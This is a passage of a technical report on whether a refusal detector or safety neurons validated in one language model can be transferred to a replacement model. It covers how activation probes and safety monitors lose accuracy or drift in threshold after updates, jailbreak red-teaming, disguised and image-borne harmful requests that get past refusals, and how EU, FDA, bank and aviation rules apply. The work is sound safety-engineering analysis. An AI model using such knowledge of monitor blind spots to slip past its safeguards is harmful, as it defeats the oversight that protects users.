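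Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that a prompt will flip, such as low confidence, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in accuracy in only one of three demonstrations, and it requires the developer to keep the old model running.

Sheng and Lu measured correct answers, not refusals, and did not study moves between model families. Other work shows that updates can increase or decrease refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured needless refusals of prompts that assign the model a demographic persona. These almost disappeared in newer Llama and Qwen models but increased in Gemma 2, where the 9-billion-parameter model refused 13% of prompts in one task. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour is more stable within families than across them.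 A company that changes families along with architecture should therefore expect more change than these updates produced.

Models can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of commercial models. Text prompts drew harmful content from OpenAI's GPT-4o 4% of the time and from its successor, GPT-5, 26% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the rate rose from under 3% in version 3.5 to about 20% in version 4.5. Both newer models refused less often. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because different people rated the two generations and some of the paper's summary figures contradict its own rates, such as a reported 4% decrease for GPT models on text prompts.

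### When the rest of the network differs

Later layers in the target model may give the matched neuron little weight, even if its activations have a correlation of 1 with the source neuron's. Suppose the source model refuses when the neuron's activation plus everything else that favours refusal exceeds 1. The target model uses the same rule but multiplies the neuron's activation by 0.1. An activation of 2 is enough to trigger a refusal in the source, but it contributes only 0.2 towards the threshold in the target.

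The same steering can also have different effects on different questions within one model. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions, so that they would give that response instead of a wrong answer. The rate of "unknown" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. A transferred refusal neuron might likewise work on borderline requests but fail when the rest of the network strongly favours answering.

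The target model may produce the behaviour through components that don't include the matched neuron. If it refuses this way, the neuron may still detect dangerous requests accurately, but switching it off will change little, as also happens when other neurons compensate for a removed one. A route to a harmful answer that bypasses the neuron, such as an unsafe tool call, is more dangerous.

A neuron tested through one interface may also have a different effect through another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the developer API. The model's neurons were presumably the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from something around the model, such as its instructions.

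### Inputs that the old tests never covered

The data used to match neurons can easily miss rare inputs. If one request in 10,000 uses a particular disguise, a random sample of 2,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The neurons could match perfectly on the sample but respond differently to that disguise. A map learned from data with poor coverage carries the same risk.

A new model may also have abilities that the old tests do not cover. Suppose the company's old assistant reads only text and the new one also reads images. A user could put a dangerous request inside a picture. The old test file contains no such prompts, and a neuron matched on text might not respond to the same words in an image. Half of Ford and colleagues' prompts included images, some with harmful text in the images themselves. They warn that text-only tests can miss regressions in how safely a model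 handles images.

### A test with fly brains

Outside language models, researchers have directly tested the effect of transferring trained parameters between matched neurons. In *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) studied the circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. They built network models from the connectomes (maps of the connections between neurons, reconstructed from brain images) of four flies. The circuit has just over 400 neurons in each fly.

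Each connectome fixed which neurons were connected and how many synapses joined them. Training determined the other parameters, including gains that scale the neurons' outputs. Some networks had a separate gain for each neuron, while others had one for each cell type. The networks had to remember a heading after its cue disappeared. After 40 steps, the trained networks were off by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees.

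Yad and Nabila then matched neurons one to one between flies and moved the trained parameters onto another fly's connections, without retraining. All the transplants failed. The median error for each pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, and guessing would give 90. The transplants' error was typically 87 times the source network's with cell-type gains and 162 times with individual gains. The second ratio is higher mainly because the source networks with individual gains had smaller errors, since both kinds of transplant performed about as badly as guessing.

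Poor matching doesn't explain the failure. In the two flies with suitable anatomical labels, the maps correctly placed every neuron of three important types and 83% of a fourth. When the researchers used the same procedure to map a network onto its own connections, the network performed as well as before. Rescaling all the target's connections barely helped.

The main cause was the network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights. To hold a heading, the network must keep its activity from fading or growing, so the factor by which the activity changes at each step has to stay very close to 1. A factor of 0.99 would leave 67% of the activity after 40 steps (0.99⁴⁰). When Yad and Nabila changed all the weights of a source network by 1%, its error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees, so they had expected the transplants to fail.

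Adding random disturbances during training made the networks more robust but less precise, and reduced the median transplant error from 79 to 53 degrees. In another experiment with such networks, the researchers refitted about 30 cell-type gains after each transplant. Error fell from 45 to 8 degrees for transplants between versions of the same fly's connectome that differed only in how software had filtered the connections, but only from 88 to 57 degrees for transplants between different flies.

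The study suggests that correctly matched neurons in AI models can still fail when their connections differ. It doesn't show that refusal neurons would fail as badly, because refusing a request is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to holding a precise value in memory. Language models also seem less fragile, since quantization, which slightly changes their weights, had little effect on Duan's probes. Yad and Nabila transferred parameters without a learned translation, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used fitted maps to carry refusal directions between language models with little loss.

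Before attempting a transfer, the company could use one of the study's checks by changing the old model's weights by 1% and repeating its refusal tests. If refusals fell sharply, the mechanism would be unlikely to survive a move to another architecture.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The company's two hundred neurons may be only one of many sets that would have passed its tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

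The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carried out each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the neurons' activations affected the output exactly as expected from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this strict causal test didn't identify a single explanation.

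The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, counting each way of interpreting a working circuit as logic gates as a separate explanation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would need to show why it would disappear.

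If it does affect refusal, finding a counterpart for every neuron on the company's list wouldn't show that the new model relies on those counterparts. Failing to find them would also be weak evidence against transfer, because another list might have better counterparts.

### Similar outputs and different representations

Two models can also give almost the same answers while representing their inputs differently. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models whose output probabilities have the form

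p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the model's final vector for the input x, and g(y) is its vector for a possible output y, such as the next token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final vectors differ only by a linear map, provided the vectors vary in every dimension.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They built two models that arrange groups of inputs differently but place each group closest to its correct answer. Lengthening the answer vectors g(y) makes both models almost certain of the correct answer, so their outputs converge while the arrangements stay different. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the difference between the outputs, measured with the distillation loss formula, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Their linear similarity score, where 1 is perfect, never rose above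 0.001.

The experiment with trained image classifiers is weaker evidence. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The two were about equally good at the task, but their outputs were not nearly identical, differing by about 1.1 on the same measure. The theorem covers only the final vectors, and the company's refusal neurons may be in earlier layers.

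High internal similarity is more reassuring only when it is close to perfect. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs of models were almost certain to be functionally similar as their representational similarity approached 1. However, this kind of functional similarity requires only that both models encode the information a task needs, so they may still use it differently.

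### Does the neuron only have to work?

The strongest reply to these objections is that the company needs only a tool that detects dangerous requests or causes refusals in the new model, which it can test directly, rather than the one true explanation of refusal. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic position, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control behaviour. The reply overcomes the theoretical limits, because a tool can be useful even if many other explanations fit, but how well it addresses the practical failures depends on the tests.

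| Cause of failure | Would a causal test in the new model catch it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale | Yes, if the engineer tries a range of thresholds or steering strengths |
| Same average on different prompts | Only if the engineer compares the models prompt by prompt |
| Later layers ignore the neuron | Yes, because forcing the neuron on doesn't cause refusals |
| Another route produces refusals | Yes, because refusals continue when the neuron is off |
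| Another route produces harmful answers | Only if the test prompts trigger that route |
| Rare inputs, new abilities or a different interface | Only if the engineer adds tests for them |

A tool can also pass a causal test for the wrong reason, especially if engineers fitted it to produce the desired output. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that connecting layers trained only on the final task often worked by producing activations far outside the receiving network's normal range. By this test, some layers even appeared more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise warns that matching only outputs can exploit irregularities in how models make decisions. The company should therefore check that the transferred neuron keeps the new model's activations within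 their usual range, and test it on kinds of prompts not used in the fitting.

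## What do rules require when a validated model is replaced?

Rules generally call for evidence about the model or product that people will use, so test results from an old model don't automatically cover its replacement. No rule appears to let a developer reuse those results on the grounds that it transferred the neurons behind them to the new model. The closest is a European code of practice, which lets a developer skip some outside scrutiny of a new model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

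When the company moves its refusal detector from the old, approved model to one with a new architecture, its obligations depend on what it sells and where. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses, while the code of practice covers only the most advanced models. US medical-device regulators can authorise a plan for future changes, and US bank supervisors advise banks on validating their models. A European aviation research project has set out checks for the whole process of building a neural network.

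### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is probably outside these areas, but the same assistant could be covered if a bank used it to assess loan applicants.

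These duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start date for stand-alone systems in these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, by 12 months to 2 August 2028. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

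After those dates, the company would have to determine whether putting a new model into a high-risk system is a substantial modification or a change it planned in advance. Either way, it would have to consider the whole system. Matched neurons could support a claim that one safeguard works as before, but the new model could still differ in accuracy, bias or resistance to misuse. A complete change of architecture would therefore be hard to present as a minor update, although this is an inference and the answer would depend on the system.

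### Relying on an earlier model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models' potential to cause large-scale harm. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The company in the example is unlikely to be one of them, but suppose that it is.

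A developer that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It can reuse parts of the model's previous assessments that are still appropriate, but this exception refers to assessments of the same model. A separately trained network with a different architecture probably wouldn't count as the same model.

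If a deliberate change undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Calling the new network a version of the old model would do little to avoid this requirement.

The Code does allow a developer to rely on a different model in one way. For a given risk, the old model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", which has three conditions:

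- The old model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed the full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the developer's report on it.
- The developer knows enough about the old model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the old model's risks are unacceptable.

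An old model could meet all three without anyone having studied its neurons. The new model must then qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The table lists the conditions for this, with an assessment of how much a refusal detector carried over from the old model would help to meet each one.

| Condition for the new model | What a carried refusal detector adds |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm | Little, because new abilities could create routes to harm that bypass the detector |
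| The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk | Nothing, because the scores measure what the model is able to do and not whether it refuses |
| No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has increased | Evidence that one safeguard still works, if the developer has tested it in the new model |

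The benchmark condition suits the company's plan in one respect, because a cheaper model may well be less capable than the old one and could then pass easily. A developer carrying neurons into a more powerful model would often fail the condition, however well the neurons matched.

The developer compares the models separately for each risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A new model might therefore count as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The developer also compares one specific version of each model, so a result for one version does not automatically cover a fine-tuned variant.

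### Does a new architecture rule this out?

Two versions of the condition about known differences are in circulation, and only one lists architecture. A PDF of the European Commission's text from July 2025 includes relevant architectural details among the differences that a developer must consider. The Future of Life Institute's web edition lists only capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and safety mitigations. A company would need to check the official English text before relying on this provision.

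The two wordings differ less in practice than they seem to. Both allow a new architecture but exclude a model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are materially higher. The PDF is stricter because it requires the developer to consider architecture directly, even if no test has yet shown a change in behaviour.

For example, suppose most of the old model's safety neurons were in its attention layers, as in Llama2-7B-Chat, and the new model replaced attention with Mamba. The company would know about a structural difference that could weaken refusals. Under the PDF's wording, it would have to explain why this difference did not materially increase the risk. Under the other wording, the difference would matter as a possible difference in safety mitigations.

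The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. This matters for a detector carried over to the new model because its measured effect there is only an estimate. If the detector caught 95 of 100 dangerous test prompts, its true catch rate could easily be 90%.

### What the developer would save

Under the European Commission's Code, similarly safe status removes four duties:

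- The developer doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the new model for that risk.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
- It doesn't have to update that report every six months, provided the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified.

The first exemption could save a developer several weeks if outside evaluation would otherwise delay the release. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, and the developer may need time before that to find qualified evaluators.

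The developer must still identify the new model's risks, run its own evaluations and send a report to the AI Office. The report must justify the claim that the new model is similarly safe, and the developer might describe the neurons transferred from the old model as part of that justification. The developer can refer to information it has already given the AI Office about the old model, which shortens the report but doesn't replace the assessment.

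A developer that relies on an old model also depends on that model remaining a safe reference. Suppose researchers discover that a simple way of disguising harmful requests gets past the old model's refusals, and the model loses that status. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped for the new one. It might want to act sooner, because a detector carried over from the old model could well fail on the same disguise.

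The Code is also unclear about whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small differences could add up over repeated replacements. A developer that accepted a one-point rise in a risky capability at each of five replacements would end up with a model five points above the last one that outsiders had examined. Each rise might look negligible, so a careful developer would keep comparing new models with the one that outsiders examined.

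### What sets off new tests?

Each developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework that describes and justifies the points at which the developer will run extra, lighter evaluations. The examples suggested in the European Commission's text define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used to run the model, or the tools and permissions available to it. A change of architecture is not among the examples, but this matters little for the company because a new model needs a full assessment before release anyway.

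The developer must also review its framework at least once a year after placing a model on the market. It must do so sooner if, for example, it is about to change how it builds models in a way that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable.

After releasing a model, a developer must update its report on the model if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents involving a similar model, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. If researchers showed that transferred detectors often miss a particular kind of request, the developer might have to reassess its new model even though the model had not changed.

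The report must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the case for release. A company that relied on a detector carried over from the old model should probably list fine-tuning among these conditions, since Duan found that it can lower a probe's catch rate.

The company's most important duty is to evaluate how well its safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The more the case for release depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper its tests must be. If the two hundred neurons are the company's main protection against dangerous requests, it must test their counterparts thoroughly in the new model and can't use the transfer as a reason to test less. Lighter tests may be enough if the neurons only back up a separate filter.

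### Plans for changing medical devices

When a manufacturer applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device that uses AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan to prepare for changes to the AI. In a notice about its guidance, the FDA (2024) recommended that the plan describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

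According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), an authorised plan can considerably shorten the time it takes to bring an improved model to market, but the manufacturer has to specify the changes in advance and carry them out exactly as planned. The guidance includes a flowchart and six scenarios that show when a manufacturer can use a plan and when it needs a new submission.

Suppose the company's assistant is part of a medical device and refuses to recommend dangerous doses. A strong plan for replacing its model would name the new architecture and describe how engineers will transfer the refusal detector. It would also set the test prompts, the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and say what happens if the new model fails. A plan only to "move to a better model" would not specify the change.

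Even then, the FDA could reasonably require a new submission, because a new architecture can change every answer the device gives. The company should ask the FDA before it builds its schedule around a plan. Ballard Spahr notes that the FDA encourages early discussion through its Q-Submission programme.

This approach is still the most promising for someone who wants transfer to speed up deployment. The regulator agrees in advance on a procedure for producing evidence, and the manufacturer later runs that procedure on the new model. Results from the old model could help justify the choice of thresholds and prompts. The manufacturer would still need new results, but it would know before it started which ones.

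### Model-risk guidance for banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 from 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

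The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence), so it does not cover the language model in the company's assistant. It leaves banks to decide which controls are suitable for such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two agencies, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

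The refusal detector is harder to classify than the language model, and a bank could reasonably argue that the guidance does or doesn't cover it. The guidance applies to non-generative AI, which could include a probe. But the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, and a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, may not be complex enough to qualify.

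If a bank did treat the detector as a model, several principles in the Federal Reserve's guidance would bear on its transfer:

- Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it takes account of the model's limitations and adds suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.
- When a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose, it should consider further analysis of the new use. Reading the activations of a different language model is arguably such a use.
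- Banks should consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. A detector carried into five assistants could give all five the same blind spot.
- The principles also apply to products from outside vendors, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

If the vendor sold its assistant without giving access to the weights or activations, a bank couldn't check whether the detector's neurons had real counterparts in the new model, so evidence about those neurons could be useless to it. The bank could still send the assistant dangerous and harmless prompts and count the refusals, but such behavioural tests would be the only evidence it could verify for itself.

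### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation safety work focuses more on how engineers build a system. Between 2020 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied how to assure neural networks in aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes their project, which developed a process called learning assurance. The report is not binding advice and creates no expectation that EASA would certify a system that follows it.

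In simplified form, the process has these steps:

1. Set the requirements for the system.
2. Collect and prepare data that meet the requirements.
3. Choose the metrics and the architectures to consider.
4. Train the candidates and select the best one.
5. Evaluate the selected model on test data.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and software.
7. Verify that the converted model still performs as required.
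8. Check that engineers used the data correctly throughout, and that the whole system meets its requirements.

A fundamental requirement in the report is that a model's performance guarantees still hold after the model moves from the development computer to the aircraft. This move is much like changing only the software framework, and even then engineers must verify the converted model.

A new architecture is a much larger change. The company would have to go back to the step where it chooses an architecture, train a new model, and repeat all the later checks. It could probably keep its requirements and much of its data, because neither depends on the network's layout. The process has no step for moving a validated component from one trained network to another, so the transferred neurons would have to be tested as part of the new network.

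Cima and colleagues also warn that evaluating several models on the same test set requires careful control, because otherwise the results may no longer support claims about new inputs. Suppose the company transfers 20 versions of its refusal detector, each of which would catch 90% of dangerous prompts in the long run. It tests them all on the same 100 prompts and keeps the best. If their errors were independent, the best one would catch about 95 on average, so the company would overstate its performance by about five percentage points. It should choose a detector on one set of prompts and report its performance on another.

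These rules may also change. The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the EU's civil aviation regulation as well as the AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### Where evidence about neurons could fit

The Code's safety chapter and the bank guidance both allow for evidence about a model's internals, though neither mentions individual neurons as evidence. Under the European Commission's Code, evaluators should have access to a model's activations where appropriate. The Code also lists a lack of explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk. The Federal Reserve's guidance lists "interpretability measures" and comparisons to other models as possible ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. Cima and colleagues devote a chapter to explainability and aim to identify gaps in learning assurance that explainability techniques might fill.

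These provisions allow a developer to present evidence about neurons, but they don't give that evidence any special legal weight. Its use depends on which model it comes from. If engineers switch off the matched neurons in the new model and refusals fall from 90% to 30%, that result is evidence about the new model and could go into its assessment. If they ran the same experiment only in the old model, the result mainly helps the developer decide what to test next.

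The Code permits this second use. When developers list the risks of a new model, they must consider relevant information about similar models. The company could therefore use the old validation record to identify which languages, prompts and side effects need attention, and draw on its published findings about transfer as general research for the assessment.

The evaluation results must come from the new model. A developer's report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company's examples would have to show how the new model responded to dangerous requests, so the company would have to run the tests on that model.

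## Does transfer save work over validating the new model afresh?

Transfer can shorten the search for a detector or control in the new model, but it saves little of the testing, which can be much more work. Even without transfer, the search may take little work if the company has kept its labelled prompts, because its engineers can run them through the new model and build a new detector or control there.

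### Four kinds of work

| Work | What engineers do in the new model | What transfer can save |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the neurons or direction | Record activations, choose a layer, fit or select the tool | Some of the search, and labelling if labels are scarce |
| Setting thresholds and strengths | Score harmless prompts, try a range of strengths | Very little, because scales differ between models |
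| Testing the effect | Switch the tool on and off, compare it with random controls, measure side effects | The design of the tests, but not their results |
| Testing the whole system | Try ordinary, rare and hostile requests with every safeguard in place | Nothing directly |

Suppose these four jobs take 4, 1, 5 and 40 working days. If transfer cuts the search from four days to one, the company finishes in 47 days instead of 50, a saving of 6%. Even a transfer that removed the search altogether would save only 8%.

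Those figures are invented, but testing a whole system can take a very long time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final version, or about 42 forty-hour weeks of work.

### Carrying a tool or rebuilding it

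The company can reuse labels that describe the text of a prompt, since a request for a poison recipe is dangerous whichever model receives it. Rebuilding can then take little work. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, built refusal directions from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector of regulatory compliance. Refitting the detector with ten new pairs of examples worked across nine models and several fine-tuned versions, with an AUC within 0.007 of the base value. However, its AUC of 0.952 on one benchmark relied on examples of the same kind of case as those in the benchmark, so ten pairs may be too few for a monitor that has to cover many kinds of request.

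Transferring a tool makes more sense when the labels describe what the old model did. If experts judged whether its answers were false or its tool calls unsafe, they would have to start again with the new model's outputs. Transfer also makes more sense if the company has deleted the old prompts for privacy reasons, or if it bought the detector from a vendor that kept the data. The company could then fit a map between the models on unlabelled prompts, provided that the prompts cover the right topics.

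A few new labels may also be more useful for testing than for fitting. With only 50 expert judgements about the new model, the company could transfer its existing detector and use all 50 to test it. If the company used all 50 to build a new detector, it would have none left for testing.

A single map can carry several tools, which spreads its cost. If m is the cost of fitting the map, c the cost of carrying each tool, r the cost of rebuilding each one and k the number of tools, carrying is cheaper when

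m + k × c < k × r

If building the map takes three days, carrying a tool over takes 0.1 days and rebuilding one takes 0.5 days, carrying saves time only if the company has at least eight tools. The map's prompts must also cover every tool's topic, so the map tends to take longer to build as the number of tools grows.

### Thresholds need new measurements

After a model update, a detector can rank prompts almost as well as before and still raise far too many false alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each model with an updated version of the same size, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged.

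The 18 comparisons fell into two groups of nine. In the first group, mostly base models replaced by versions trained to follow instructions, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight cases. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

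The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a company that checked only AUC would have missed it. The opposite failure, catching fewer harmful prompts, is more dangerous. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

For example, suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so it flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average and flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. AUC stays the same because the prompts are still in the same order.

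The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using the updated model's scores on 1,000 stored or fresh harmless prompts. In the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Mapping the new activations back to the old model's coordinates was much less reliable. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge map and in 13 of 27 with an orthogonal map.

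Duan had reported that, of 216 probes, 111 needed repair and such maps repaired all of them. The two results are compatible because Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70, and AUC does not depend on the probe's decision threshold. A developer could therefore repair a probe's ranking with a map and still have to reset its threshold.

After resetting a threshold, the company still has to run labelled dangerous prompts through the new model to measure how many dangerous requests the detector now catches.

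Stricter targets also require more harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, and a count of ten typically varies by about three by chance. For a target of 0.05%, the company would need 20,000 prompts to have ten above the threshold.

### How many tests are enough?

If the new model fails on a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p at 95% confidence, the company needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

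n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The table gives the number of tests required, including cases where the company allows one or two failures. The company has to choose how many failures to allow before it sees the results.

| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

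Even a good model can fail the strictest version of the test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of passing all 299 tests is only 22%. A company that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test.

These numbers apply to each claim separately. To support a rate below 1% for every combination of ten request categories and five languages, the company would need about 15,000 tests. The tests must also be independent. If the company tests 30 prompts in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the outcome, it has effectively run only 30 tests. With no failures, those would support only a rate below about 9.5%.

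In hostile testing, people search deliberately for weak points, so the results don't estimate how often safeguards would fail on a random sample of requests. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older set of safeguards and two in 226,000 against a newer one. Those rates help to compare the two sets under attack.

### Could a good match reduce the number of tests?

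A matched neuron doesn't change the number of tests needed, which depends only on the failure rate and the confidence required. A correlation of 0.95 between two neurons is not a test of whether the new model refuses. It could reduce the number of tests only if past transfers had shown that models with such matches rarely fail.

Bayesian statistics can make use of such a record. If the record justified treating the new model as if it had already passed 200 tests without a failure, the company would need only 99 more. In the usual statistical model for this calculation, that starting point amounts to assuming that about 13% of comparable transfers produce a failure rate above 1%, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13.

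To support a figure as low as 13% at 95% confidence, the company would need about 21 comparable transfers in a row with failure rates below 1%. Establishing each of those rates takes about 300 tests, so the company would have run 6,300 tests to save 200. That much testing could still be worthwhile for a developer that replaces models often, or for several developers that pooled their results.

The record would also have to cover earlier transfers that involved similar behaviours and changes of architecture and used the same matching procedure, including failed attempts. It should include replacements where the match was poor, because if those models failed no more often than the well-matched ones, the match would add nothing to what the company could learn from replacements in general.

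There appears to be no record showing whether transfer saves work over validating the new model afresh. Armstrong and colleagues' 110 pairs come closest, but they all involve the same 11 models, so they aren't independent. The refusal tests also used only harmless prompts.

### What developers do with monitors

Published accounts of how developers build activation monitors contain little about what happens to a monitor when its model is replaced. Kramár and colleagues describe in detail how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini. The main text of their paper doesn't cover replacing the model, but it does show which parts of the work a developer could keep.

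The datasets are the easiest part to reuse. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short examples of attacks, along with harmless questions that resemble them. A developer would have to record the new model's activations on these texts, but could keep most of the labels. The developer could also set a new threshold by applying the original rule to the new model's scores. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions.

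The probe's design may be more valuable than any particular set of trained weights. With 100 random seeds per design, choosing the best seed on validation data typically reduced the test error by 0.003, while moving from the simplest linear probe to the best design reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025. Training on very long prompts was 22 times as expensive, and a good design made it unnecessary. A developer could reuse the design without matching any neurons, but would have to check that it also works best in the new model.

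Classifiers that read text are easier to move between models because they don't depend on the monitored model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues compared text classifiers guarding two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and judged that the difference between the models had little effect on the comparison. However, text classifiers need more computation than linear probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

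In Anthropic's newer safeguards, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses both a probe and a text classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system. A developer using this design could keep the text classifier when replacing a model, and send it more of the traffic until engineers had rebuilt and tested the probes. That would take more computation for a while, but the new model wouldn't depend on an untested monitor.

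For updates within one architecture, Duan tested both repairing and rebuilding probes. Retraining them on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance across 42 cases. Duan also trained a predictor to rank monitors by their risk of failure before anyone tests the update. Checking the 30% it ranked riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large failures than choosing monitors by past averages. But this advantage was smallest for a model that was not in the predictor's training data, which is the company's situation. Duan describes the predictor as triage and warns that it must not replace measurement.

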